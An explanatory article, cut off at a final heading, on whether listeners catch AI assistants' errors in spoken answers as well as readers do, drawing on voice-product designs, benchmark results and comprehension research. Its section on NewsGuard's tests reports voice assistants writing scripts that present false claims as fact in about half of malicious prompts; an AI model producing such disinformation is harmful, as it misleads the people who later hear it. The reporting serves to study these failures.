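# Do people notice AI errors in spoken answers as well as in written ones?

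## Spoken answers from AI assistants and the errors they contain

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Siri and Alexa can answer questions aloud. This is called voice mode, whether or not text also appears on a screen. The language models behind these assistants make mistakes in speech as they do in writing, such as false statements, contradictions and omissions of important warnings. In everyday use, the user usually has to catch these mistakes.

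A reader who doubts a figure can go back two lines and compare. A listener mostly can't, because speech is transient, unless they replay the answer or remember it. The modality (here, hearing or reading) may therefore change how many errors people notice. This is hard to test on real products because an assistant's spoken and written answers often differ in content as well. The spoken answer tends to be shorter, a weaker model may have produced it, and the assistant may have misheard the question. So the number of errors a listener misses depends first on how many the assistant makes, and of what kind.

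### How an assistant produces a spoken answer

The oldest design for a spoken assistant uses three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that replies were slow and that information could get lost between models. The worst case is a speech recognition error, because the language model receives only the text and answers the wrong question as fluently as the right one.

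ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode used the next design, in which a single model takes in audio and produces audio. It was quicker, but it still waited for silence before replying and sometimes mistook a short pause or a passing noise for the end of the user's turn.

GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time ("full duplex") and uses two models. A speaking model runs the conversation. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the speaking model passes it to a text model, GPT‑5.5 at launch, keeps talking while it waits, and then works the result into the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports that the speaking models are less capable than GPT‑5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. The quality of an answer therefore depends on whether the speaking model passes the question on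 or answers it alone.

Models that produce audio directly can also go wrong in a way that a chain rarely does. Some of them generate text internally alongside the sound, and the two can disagree. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scored the internal text and the spoken answer separately for a speech model named Step‑Audio 2. On a set of spoken mathematics questions, a change in the training method moved the accuracy of the internal text by less than two points but cut the accuracy of the spoken answer from 36% to 11%. Nearly all of that loss must have arisen between the text and the sound. (The researchers scored an automatic transcript of the audio, so garbled speech counts as a wrong answer too.)

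### The products in use at the end of 2026

ChatGPT Voice now runs on GPT‑Live‑1.1, with a second model, GPT‑Live‑1.1 Quip, for free users. OpenAI will retire the two older voice modes on 11 December 2026, according to its help page *ChatGPT Voice*. OpenAI says more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, but that figure includes people who use Dictation, which only turns speech into text. Fewer people hear spoken answers, and the company's announcement doesn't say how many.

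Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). Apple used Google's Gemini models in training it, and advertises that it answers questions from the web on virtually any topic (Apple, 2026). It was not available on iPhone or iPad in the European Union at launch, which Apple attributes to EU competition law (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). Google offers Gemini Live and Amazon offers Alexa+. Businesses can build telephone agents on the same technology. In September, OpenAI opened GPT‑Live‑1 to outside developers, with telephone support (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Atty Eleti, the product lead for ChatGPT Voice, told reporters that voice could become "kind of the primary interface to computing" (Axios, *OpenAI bets voice will become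 AI's primary interface with new models*, 2026).

Current voice products sometimes show text as well as playing sound. ChatGPT Voice displays its reply while speaking it, so a user who is looking at the screen can read along. But it also runs with the phone locked and through a car's display, where reading along is impossible or dangerous. The user can read the saved transcript in the chat afterwards, but OpenAI says it may not exactly match what either side said, particularly after overlapping speech or background noise. The wording a user checks later may therefore differ slightly from what they heard.

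### Errors, sorted by what a listener needs to catch them

To work out who will notice an error, it is more useful to sort errors by what a listener needs in order to notice them than by cause, as engineers usually do.

| Error | Invented example | What the listener needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | "Two tablets a day", then a minute later "three" | Memory of the first statement |
| False fact the listener knows to be false | Sydney as the capital of Australia | The right fact, called to mind in time |
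| False fact outside the listener's knowledge | A refund rule that does not exist | Another source to check against |
| Missing caveat or source | First aid for a head injury, with no advice to see a doctor | An idea of what a full answer would contain |
| Misheard question | An answer about fifteen milligrams to a question about fifty | The original question, held against the answer |

Internal contradictions are the kind of error most affected by the transience of speech, because a listener has to remember the first statement until the second arrives, while a reader has both on the page. When the error concerns a fact the person doesn't know, whether the answer is spoken or written ought to matter much less at the moment they encounter it. Someone who doesn't know a refund rule can't tell that it is invented just by hearing or reading it, although a reader can more easily copy the sentence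 into a search engine.

That group also includes misreadings aloud, which occur only in speech. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, notes that an agent can complete a customer's task correctly in the database while misreading the confirmation code aloud or making up a detail of company policy. It therefore checks codes, dates and dollar amounts in the audio itself. A customer who writes down the wrong code has no reason to doubt it until it fails.

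A spoken answer that leaves something out may contain no false statement for the listener to notice. A missing source is at least easy to describe, since the assistant didn't say where the claim came from, and some assistants are designed to say their sources aloud. The people who most need a warning are often the least able to tell that it is missing.

Misheard questions differ from other errors because the user knows what they asked. Users can often tell that the assistant misheard them because the reply is off the subject. The mistake is harder to notice when the reply would fit both the question asked and the one heard, as when the user asks about one dose of a drug and the assistant hears another.

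### How often the products repeat falsehoods

In early 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, tested three consumer products, ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+, on 20 false claims, five each on health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *Risky AI*). It gave each product 60 prompts, three per claim: a neutral one asking whether the claim was true, a leading one that assumed it was true and asked why or how it happened, and a malicious one requesting a script that presented it as fact. ChatGPT Voice repeated the falsehood 13 times, Gemini Live 14 times and Alexa+ never.

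The overall error rates combine very different results for different types of prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini each gave false answers to 5% of neutral questions. On leading questions the rates were 10% for ChatGPT and 20% for Gemini, and on malicious prompts they were 50% and 45%. (The opening paragraph of *Risky AI* swaps the last two figures, but the totals add up only with ChatGPT at 50%.) A person who requests a fake radio bulletin knows it is fake, so the malicious prompts reveal little about errors that an ordinary user has to catch, though they matter for anyone who hears the clip later. The neutral rate is the relevant one for ordinary users, but it rests on one false answer in twenty for each product, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

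Alexa+ gave no false answers, but the scoring counted a refusal to answer as a pass, so its twenty responses were not necessarily all good answers. Amazon attributes the result to its guardrails and its partnerships with news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters. That may be right, but as Blachez and colleagues acknowledge, the companies disclose too little about their systems for outsiders to explain the difference between the assistants.

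The test also doesn't show that voice is worse than text. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit of text chatbots used the same three kinds of prompt and found false claims in 35% of answers overall and in 17% of Gemini's, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Gemini Live's 23% falls between those figures, but the two tests used different claims and were run at different times. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating the same audit a few weeks later would probably produce different outputs.

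The ChatGPT result is also dated. Until July 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT‑4o‑era model with a 2024 knowledge cutoff. In April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that many people would not guess this, because an AI they can talk to feels like it should be the smartest. Users who trusted the voice mode because they had learned to trust ChatGPT in text were relying on a different, weaker system.

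### Whether the same question gets a worse answer by voice

Before language models arrived, spoken answers were sometimes less accurate than written ones. Stanford HAI's *Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (2021) describes a study in which researchers asked four voice assistants about screening for 11 types of cancer. The top web pages that the assistants found gave an accurate screening age 60 to 70% of the time. Google Assistant's spoken answers were about as accurate, at 64%, but Microsoft Cortana's were accurate only 45% of the time.

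In the largest recent comparison, *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewrote 2,931 questions from established text benchmarks to sound natural aloud, then tested 12 voice systems against leading text models. Averaged over five kinds of task, the best text models got 54.0% right and the best voice systems 11.3%. In competition mathematics, GPT‑5 scored 74.8% in text, while GPT‑realtime, a voice model from the same company, scored 6.1%. The gap was smaller on short factual questions, which are closer to what people ask a phone, at 48.3% for text and 27.4% for voice. These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the factual questions were deliberately hard and the graders labelled questions a model declined to answer separately.

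Lin and colleagues explain the gap by comparing drafting with live performance. A text model can try a line of reasoning, drop it and start again before the user sees anything. A voice model has to start talking within a second or two and can't take back what it has said, so an early error carries through the rest of the answer. The models that stream speech directly tended to give answers that were fluent but wrong, which matters for listeners because a halting or confused reply would have warned them.

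Lin and colleagues say their study can't separate the effect of voice from the effect of putting a weaker model behind it. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gets a little further by testing agents on 278 customer-service tasks, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight, with simulated customers. GPT‑5, working in text and with time to reason, completed 85%. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51% with clean audio, and 26 to 38% with background noise, interruptions and a range of accents. But with clean audio, the voice agents came close to text models that reply without reasoning first, which suggests that much of the gap comes from thinking time. Accents lowered performance more than any other single factor, but their effect varied widely between agents. xAI's agent lost 38% of its clean-audio performance to them, while Google's lost almost none.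 People with unfamiliar accents may therefore have more errors to catch.

*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same models, Qwen and Phi‑4, on both spoken and written questions. On most types of task, the gap between speech and text was under 8 points, and on two types the models did slightly better with speech. Almost all of the overall difference came from one kind of puzzle, in which people vouch for or accuse one another and the model must keep track of who said what to work out who is honest. The models scored 87% and 92% on these puzzles in text, but both fell to chance in speech. Prompting them to list the people first recovered 16 points for Qwen and 24 for Phi‑4.

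People also word things differently when they talk. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) examined how a small text model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed clean, casually spoken and formally spoken versions of 80 questions. Casual speech made the questions 23% longer and drew almost six times as much of the model's attention to filler words. Adding fillers to a clean question lowered accuracy, but removing them from a casual one did not restore it, so fillers are only part of the problem. Formal speech did much less harm. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the models in current consumer products, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

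All the voice systems in the two big comparisons predate GPT‑Live. GPT‑Live hands hard questions to a text model, which directly addresses the problem that Lin and colleagues describe. They tried a similar split, with GPT‑5 reasoning and a second model narrating, and it did better than the other voice systems but still fell well short of text. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Live‑1 beats Advanced Voice Mode on expert science questions, difficult web searches and telephone support tasks. The gap between voice and text has probably narrowed, but it is hard to say by how much on ordinary factual questions, because the system card covers safety and includes no factual error rate.

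### What a spoken reply leaves out

In *Not the Same Protector*, a study from the summer of 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined omissions in products from after the GPT‑Live release. They wrote a message of about 120 words from a distressed person who had been injured in a fight over a borrowed item. They typed it into the text versions of four assistants and played recordings of it by ten speakers to the voice versions, collecting 30 replies from each. They then coded whether each reply told the person to get medical care. UK guidance on head injuries supports this advice in such cases, even when nobody knows how bad the injury is.

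| Assistant | Median words, text | Median words, voice | Advised medical care, text | Advised medical care, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 217 | 76 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 404 | 44 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT | 118 | 113 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Grok | 388 | 42 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Gemini also left out other things when speaking. It advised keeping away from the other person in 26 text replies but only 1 spoken one, and asked whether the user was safe in 28 text replies but only 8 spoken ones. GPT asked about safety more often aloud, 15 times compared with 4 in text. Almost all spoken replies still expressed sympathy, including every one from Gemini and Grok. A listener could easily feel well looked after by Grok's answer without having heard that they should see a doctor.

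Length may be only part of the reason some spoken replies left out the medical advice. A 42-word reply has less room than a 388-word one, and within each assistant's spoken replies, those with the advice were longer. But GPT left out the advice in 9 of 30 spoken replies, even though its spoken replies were about as long as its written ones. Lee and colleagues also point to Gemini, which gave the advice every time in 45-word replies when they reached it through the developers' interface, but 25 times out of 30 in 44-word replies from the app. The Gemini comparison is weaker evidence because the two routes led to different models. The GPT replies came through Work, ChatGPT's interface for tasks, so they may not match what an ordinary chat would give.

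The study used only one story in one language, and more advice is not always better. Still, the fall from 30 to 10 is too large to be chance, and the direction was the same for all four assistants. The fall also complicates any comparison of listeners with readers, because the two groups may face different errors, so an experiment comparing them has to give both groups the same words.

### The steps between an error and a catch

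Suppose an assistant tells someone who is cooking that chicken is safe at an internal temperature of 54 degrees Celsius (the usual advice is 74). To catch the error, the cook must first be paying attention when the assistant says the number, and understand it as 54. The cook must then either know that 54 is too low or have heard an earlier sentence in the same answer that contradicts it, and must also notice the conflict, a step psychologists call error detection. Finally, the cook must either check the figure immediately or remember the doubt long enough to act on it.

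Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of catching an error is the product of the chances at each step. If each of the five succeeds 90% of the time, the cook catches the error 59% of the time. Modest losses at two or three steps can add up to a large overall loss, and an experiment that measures only the final result can't show which step is weak. The remedies also differ by step. A slower voice may help a cook understand the answer, but it won't help one who never knew the right temperature.

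### Measuring how well people tell true from false

Researchers often skip the steps and ask people to judge what they heard. One common measure is perceived credibility, which is how accurate, believable or trustworthy a person rates a message, whether or not it is true. On its own, it is a poor measure of whether people catch errors, since a pleasant voice might raise the ratings of good and bad answers alike. Discernment is the difference between a person's credibility ratings for accurate and inaccurate messages. If someone rates accurate answers 5.5 out of 7 and inaccurate ones 4.0, their discernment is 1.5. If a voice raises both ratings by half a point, discernment stays at 1.5, even though the person now believes the false answers more. Experiments that compare the credibility of spoken and written answers therefore need to measure both the ratings and discernment.

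When people give a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating, researchers use signal detection theory, a method for separating skill from caution. A hit is a false statement that the person calls false. A false alarm is a true statement that the person calls false. The function z turns each proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. Two quantities follow:

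- Sensitivity, d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms), is how well the person tells true from false. Zero means no better than guessing.
- Response bias, c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2, is how ready the person is to call anything false. A positive value means reluctance, and a negative one means suspicion.

Some invented figures show why both are necessary.

| Person | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
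|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| First listener | 50% | 9% | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Second listener | 50% | 36% | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Suppose a reader misses 30% of false statements and two listeners each miss half. The first listener can tell true from false about as well as the reader but is more reluctant to object, perhaps because interrupting a voice feels rude. A reminder that the assistant makes mistakes might be enough to fix this. The second listener is as willing to object as the reader but has largely lost the ability to tell which statements are false, so a reminder would mostly lead them to object to more true statements. An experiment that plays only false answers would give both listeners the same score, because it measures only how often people catch errors.

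## Understanding what is heard compared with what is read

To catch a wrong cooking temperature, a listener has to understand what the assistant said. Experiments going back to the 1950s suggest that, on average, people understand speech about as well as writing, so a general difference in comprehension may not explain why listeners miss errors. But reading has an advantage in some conditions, and these tend to resemble checking an answer, such as when people have to connect one statement with another or go back over a difficult passage.

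### Averages across 46 studies

Clinton-Lisell (2021), in *Listening Ears or Reading Eyes*, pooled 46 studies, with 4,687 participants in all, that compared reading comprehension with listening comprehension. The studies dated from 1955 to 2020 and covered both schoolchildren and adults, according to Tech & Learning's *Listen Without Guilt*. Because they used different tests, Clinton-Lisell put the results on a common scale, known as g:

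g = J × (readers' mean score − listeners' mean score) / SD

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. A positive g means readers did better. For example, if readers average 73 marks on a test and listeners 70, with a standard deviation of 15, g is about 0.2.

In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least that large if reading and listening were really equal. The last column converts g into the share of listeners an average reader would outscore, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

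| Comparison | g | p | Listeners an average reader outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | .23 | 53% |
| Readers set their own pace | 0.13 | .049 | 55% |
| Experimenter set the readers' pace | −0.32 | .16 | 37% |
| Literal questions | −0.01 | .93 | 50% |
| General comprehension questions | 0.15 | .05 | 56% |
| Inferential questions | 0.36 | .02 | 64% |

The overall difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The 95% range, calculated from the p value, is roughly −0.05 to 0.19, so listeners are unlikely to be at a large disadvantage on average.

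The type of question matters more. Literal questions cover what the text stated, such as the dose of a medicine, while inferential questions require the person to connect statements with each other or with what they already know. Catching an error is usually closer to inference. If an assistant recommends taking a tablet with food and later suggests taking it on waking, an hour before breakfast, a listener could answer a literal question about either sentence and still not notice that they conflict. The result for inferential questions is therefore a better guide to missed errors than the overall result.

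It is still an indirect guide. Its 95% range is about 0.05 to 0.65, and Clinton-Lisell split the studies in several ways, so one split was more likely to look significant by chance. Comprehension questions also prompt people to work something out. Nobody prompts the user of a voice assistant to compare one sentence with another, so both readers and listeners probably do worse at checking than their comprehension scores suggest.

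Readers did slightly better than listeners when they could set their own pace and go back. When the experimenter set the pace, readers had no advantage, and if anything listeners did better. This suggests that readers benefit more from being able to control their reading than from seeing the words. But the two results come from different sets of studies, so differences in the texts or the people could also explain why they differ.

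None of the experiments let listeners control the pace, as Tech & Learning points out. People using a voice assistant often can, by interrupting and asking it to repeat a sentence. *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), a study of faster ways to collect descriptions of images, includes a small test in which listeners could replay the audio. Eight people answered five questions about each image using written and spoken material. They were 15 seconds faster and 6.38% more accurate when reading, even though they replayed the audio 2.2 times on average to find details. The gap was wider for complicated scenes such as city streets. Eight people are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the result fits Del Tufo's explanation in *What neuroscience says about reading versus listening* that rewinding is less precise than scanning a page and interrupts the flow of listening.

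The difference between listening and reading also depends on the kind of text. Del Tufo writes that the two are more alike for simple stories than for nonfiction that explains facts or how things work, which is most of what people ask an assistant for. Research on audiobooks adds little evidence, because most of it took place in classrooms where pupils had the printed text in front of them while they listened. Few of those studies compared listening with reading directly, and few used factual prose or older students without particular learning needs. Audiobooks without the printed text tended to help younger pupils more than print did, probably because young children are still learning to read.

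A more recent experiment, Hintz's *Modality bias in learning*, did use factual texts with adults. The 153 participants, all native German speakers, read about four unfamiliar topics and heard about four others, and were asked to memorise as many facts as possible. Each text was about 600 words long, and the written texts stayed on screen for as long as the recordings lasted, about four minutes and 45 seconds. People later answered more questions correctly about the topics they had read, and those who processed sounds slowly did particularly badly with speech. This seems to conflict with Clinton-Lisell's result for literal questions. One likely reason is that the recordings ran at only about 126 words a minute, which would have given many readers time to reread parts of the text. Participants also took eight other tests before the questions, so the scores reflect memory as well as understanding.

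### How long a spoken answer takes

Speech is usually slower than silent reading. Brysbaert combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute. The table applies these rates to a 300-word answer that contains two contradictory sentences 60 words apart.

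| | Words a minute | Whole answer | Between the two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow narrator | 140 | 129 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Middling narrator | 160 | 113 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Fast narrator | 180 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Slow reader | 175 | 103 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average reader | 238 | 76 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Fast reader | 300 | 60 seconds | 12 seconds |

A listener has to remember the first sentence for about 23 seconds if the narrator speaks at a medium pace, while understanding everything said in between. An average reader who never looks back has to remember it for about 15 seconds. The extra seven or eight seconds may make the contradiction a little harder for the listener to catch. A slow reader has no such advantage over someone listening to a fast narrator, but can still look back.

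Most spoken replies are much shorter than 300 words, as they were in the comparison of replies to an injured person. *EgoVoice* (2026), a test of assistants that guide people through practical tasks, found that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 spoke an average of 51.6 words at a time (about 19 seconds at 160 words a minute), compared with 24.2 for Gemini Live and 8.3 for a human instructor. When replies are this short, two statements 60 words apart will often fall in different replies, and the user's own words between them make the gap longer than the table suggests.

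Slowing the voice gives listeners more time to think about each sentence, but it also increases the time between sentences they need to compare. Speeding it up has the opposite effect, up to a point. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which Ronald Carver, a reading researcher, presented 100-word passages at rates from about 80 to 500 words a minute, some as speech and some as text. Understanding fell as the rate rose, in much the same way for speech and text. People took in the most information per minute at about 300 words a minute, whether they were listening or reading.

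Other researchers disagree about the limit for speech. An earlier experiment found that the best rate was 300 words a minute for reading and 200 for listening. A study of radio news recommended 170 for dense bulletins and 190 for lighter ones. The limit also depends on the task. In a 1989 study that Brysbaert cites, listeners could still answer questions about series of numbers and letters at nearly twice the normal speed, but they understood a lecture less well with any increase in speed. Someone who plays an assistant at a higher speed might therefore write down a booking code correctly but lose track of the reasoning.

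### Reading without being able to look back

The meta-analysis can't show that rereading is what helps readers, because readers and listeners differ in other ways too. In a better test, everyone reads, and the only difference is whether they can reread.

Readers' eyes return to earlier words about 10 to 15% of the time, according to Mikulak's *Don't Believe What You Read Only Once* (2014). Schotter, Tran and Rayner tested what these movements contribute in an experiment, *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)* (2014). Forty college students read sentences on a screen while equipment tracked their eyes. Some sentences appeared normally. In the others, the computer replaced each word with a row of x's as soon as the student's eyes moved past it, so students who looked back found only x's. The students then answered questions about what they had read.

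Readers understood the masked sentences less well. With normal sentences, they understood about as much when they had looked back as when they hadn't. Schotter and colleagues' explanation was that people look back mainly when they have failed to understand something, and rereading brings them up to the level of those who understood it the first time. When the words were masked, readers couldn't reread them.

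The experiment separates transience from pacing. The students still decided how long to spend on each word and lost only the ability to go back to it, which listeners also lack. Transience can therefore reduce understanding even when people control the speed.

The match with listening is imperfect, though. All the sentences that Schotter and colleagues analysed came from a set built around "garden paths", which lead a reader towards the wrong grammatical structure. An invented example is "After the nurse washed the patient asked for a towel", where the reader at first thinks the nurse washed the patient. Some versions were straightforward, and masking harmed understanding of those too, so the result doesn't depend on the ambiguity. But a speaker would normally pause after "washed", so a listener would probably never make the mistake. Listeners can also briefly remember the sound of the last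 few words, which may partly replace a short look back.

Rereading also doesn't always correct a misunderstanding. In other experiments with garden-path sentences, rereading wasn't linked to correct answers, and people often kept their first, mistaken interpretation after going back. They may sometimes reread to confirm what they already think. People could miss an error in an assistant's answer on a second look for the same reason. Schotter and colleagues measured understanding of correct sentences, so their result can't show how often people would have noticed a false one. A reasoning experiment in which people couldn't reread addresses that question more directly.

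Rereading seems to be one of the main ways readers adjust to a harder task. Weiss and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Comprehension demands modulate re-reading, but not first-pass reading behavior*, found that readers who needed to understand a text more thoroughly changed how they reread it, but not their first pass through it. A listener who suddenly needs to be careful, perhaps because the answer has turned to drug doses, can't adjust this way without stopping the assistant.

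### Long explanations and short ones

Educational researchers have studied the same problem in lessons that combine a picture with an explanation. They have long found that students often learn more from a diagram when they hear the explanation than when they read it, which is called the modality effect. Students who listen can keep their eyes on the diagram instead of looking back and forth between it and the text.

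Leahy and Sweller (2011), in *Cognitive load theory, modality of presentation and the transient information effect*, showed that this advantage depends on the length of the explanation. They taught primary school pupils to read a temperature graph, which every pupil saw while either hearing or reading an explanation. In the first experiment, with 24 pupils, the readers did better. Leahy and Sweller suspected that the spoken explanation was too long for working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. When they shortened both versions and repeated the experiment with 64 pupils, the listeners did better. They use the term "transient information effect" for the loss of learning that occurs when written text, which stays available, is replaced by speech, which doesn't.

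The same researchers repeated the test with older pupils in *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information* (2015). Boys aged 14 to 15 at two Sydney schools learned to calculate slopes from a contour map, 71 in the first experiment and 100 in the second. They read or heard the explanation in either long or short sections. The slides advanced automatically, and every group spent 663 seconds on the lesson before answering ten questions.

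| Experiment and section length | Average words per slide | Listeners' score out of 10 | Readers' score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, long | 52 | 2.57 | 5.05 |
| First, short | 15 | 5.55 | 5.50 |
| Second, long | 52 | 4.08 | 5.18 |
| Second, short | 13 | 7.53 | 5.52 |

With long sections, listeners in the first experiment scored about half as much as readers. That is a g of about 0.9 on Clinton-Lisell's scale, far above the averages in the meta-analysis, but it comes from only 35 boys. In the second experiment, readers again did better, but the difference was only about 0.4 and could have been chance. Leahy and Sweller point out that the boys in the second experiment were half a year further on in their schooling and came from a school with better results, so the long explanation may not have overloaded them. With the shortest sections, listeners outscored readers by about 0.8.

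Leahy and Sweller attribute the disadvantage of long speech to how people work through a difficult statement. A reader can take one phrase, match it to the map while ignoring the rest, and then return for the next phrase. A listener has to remember the whole statement while looking for the right place on the map. The difficulty depends on how many pieces of information a person has to hold in mind at once, and length is only a rough measure of that. A single sentence with a formula may therefore be harder to follow by ear than a long story. The researchers left the formulas on the screen even for the listeners because they judged that formulas would be unintelligible if only spoken.

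The long sections averaged 52 words, almost exactly as many as gpt-realtime-2 spoke at a time in *EgoVoice*. A spoken reply of that length won't necessarily overload an adult, though. The boys were learning an unfamiliar calculation and had to connect each sentence to a map, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a museum's opening hours has much less to hold in mind. The boys' task was more like looking at an electricity bill while the assistant explains how the supplier worked out the total. Listening may be the better way to check the bill if the explanation is short, because the user can keep looking at the figures, but a written version is probably safer for a long explanation.

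The boys' difficulty ratings did not reliably reflect how well they had learned. In the first experiment, those who heard long sections rated the lesson harder than those who read them (5.57 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale). In the second, their ratings were about the same as the readers' (3.12 against 3.40), although their average score was still more than a point lower.

### Listeners who differ from the average

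Clinton-Lisell included only studies of competent readers, so the near-zero average doesn't apply to people who find reading hard. Del Tufo explains that many people with dyslexia struggle to turn written words into sounds, a step that listening lets them skip. For them, voice mode may make an assistant's errors easier to catch. Hearing and reading the words together might help them further, but Clinton-Lisell (2023) found too few studies of struggling readers to tell (*Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?*).

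People listening in a second language are more likely to be at a disadvantage. *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) reports the best evidence, from an online test with 1,409 volunteers. Each volunteer heard short recordings by VoiceOver, the synthetic voice that reads the screen aloud on Apple devices, and could play each one only once. They picked out a word from a list of rhymes, answered simple yes-or-no questions and typed out sentences such as "Bananas grow on trees". The recordings sped up after good results and slowed down after poor ones, until the test settled on the fastest rate each person could follow.

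On average, that rate was 298 words a minute, well above the normal speaking rate of 120 to 180. Native English speakers could follow speech about 9 points faster on VoiceOver's 100-point speed scale than other people of the same age. Each additional year of age lowered the rate by about a fifth of a point, so for a sighted person, being a non-native speaker made as much difference as being about 44 years older. Age, native language and visual impairment together explained only 6% of the variation between people, so they are a poor basis for predicting how well a particular person listens.

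These results show that most people can make out short, simple sentences well above the normal speaking rate, but not that they can follow a paragraph of unfamiliar facts at 298 words a minute. The lower rates for non-native speakers matter at ordinary speeds too, because listeners working hard to recognise words probably have less attention left for judging whether the claims are true. A reader with the same command of English can at least slow down.

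Blind people who use screen readers, programs that read the contents of a screen aloud, can learn to understand very fast speech. In *Ultra-fast speech comprehension in blind subjects engages primary visual cortex*, Dietrich, Hertrich and Ackermann (2013) asked 14 blind and 12 sighted Germans to repeat sentences from a synthetic voice. At 8 syllables a second, already faster than normal speech, the blind listeners repeated 84% of the words and the sighted ones 81%. At 16 syllables a second, the blind listeners repeated 60% and the sighted ones 9%. The blind listeners' scores ranged from 0% to 93%.

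Much of the skill of following fast speech seems to come from practice. Among the visually impaired people in Bragg and colleagues' test, those who had used a screen reader for longer could generally follow faster speech, although the benefit shrank with age. As a whole, visually impaired participants could follow only slightly faster speech than sighted ones, at 301 words a minute against 297. Visually impaired participants under 45 typically had the highest rates of any group and those over 45 had the lowest, perhaps because the older ones had started using screen readers later in life.

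Skilled listeners aren't necessarily better at catching errors, though. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (2020), Hong, Vaing and colleagues asked 12 blind and 12 sighted people to dictate text to a device, listen as a synthetic voice read back what the device had recognised, and identify the mistakes. The researchers expected the blind participants, who had much more experience with synthetic speech, to do better. But the blind participants found only about 40% of the errors, and the sighted participants did about as well, at 38% according to *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024). In an earlier study, sighted people missed about half of such errors at 200 words a minute, a rate that most of Bragg and colleagues' volunteers could have followed easily.

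Errors in dictation should be relatively easy to notice, because people know what they said and are listening for mistakes. But speech recognition often replaces a word with one that sounds almost the same, which makes the error unusually hard to hear. When an assistant gives the wrong temperature for chicken, it usually pronounces the number clearly. Most listeners will understand the number but may not notice that it is wrong.

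## Noticing a false detail in a spoken sentence

People can understand a sentence, know the relevant fact and still not notice that the sentence is wrong. In the classic demonstration, researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People usually say "two", although many know that the Ark was Noah's. They miss the wrong word because it fits the topic, an effect psychologists call a semantic illusion.

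An assistant's answer can contain the same kind of error. Suppose it advises someone to take Tylenol with food because ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. Tylenol contains paracetamol, not ibuprofen, and many people who keep both at home know this. But both are common painkillers and the advice sounds sensible, so even someone who knows the difference could easily miss the error.

### Why knowing a fact isn't enough

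*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) describes the best-supported explanation, which has two stages. People first compare the sentence quickly and roughly with what they remember, then check the individual words only if the match is poor. The Moses question matches the story of the Ark in almost every respect, and Moses resembles Noah, since both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If the question names Richard Nixon instead, the match is poor and the illusion disappears.

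People often miss a wrong word even when they know the correct fact. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this with 200 people online. Each person answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong word, and could always choose "This question can't be answered in this form". Afterwards they answered direct questions about the same facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. They fell for 54% of the distorted questions, and still fell for 52% when the analysis left out those whose facts they had got wrong in the direct questions.

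Reviewing the facts beforehand doesn't help much either. *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis (Büttner, 2002), tabulates the experiments of the previous two decades. In two of them, from 1991, the psychologists Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit had people study some of the relevant facts just before the test. These people answered faster, but they still fell for 31% of the distorted questions about facts they had studied, compared with 35% of those about facts they hadn't.

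Most people in Reder and Kusbit's study apparently never noticed the wrong word in a question, rather than noticing it and politely answering the question they thought the speaker meant. Reder and Kusbit asked some people to ignore small errors and others to object to them. If people normally noticed an error and then overlooked it, objecting should have been easier, because ignoring the error takes an extra step. Instead, people were faster and more accurate when they could ignore errors.

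### How many errors readers miss

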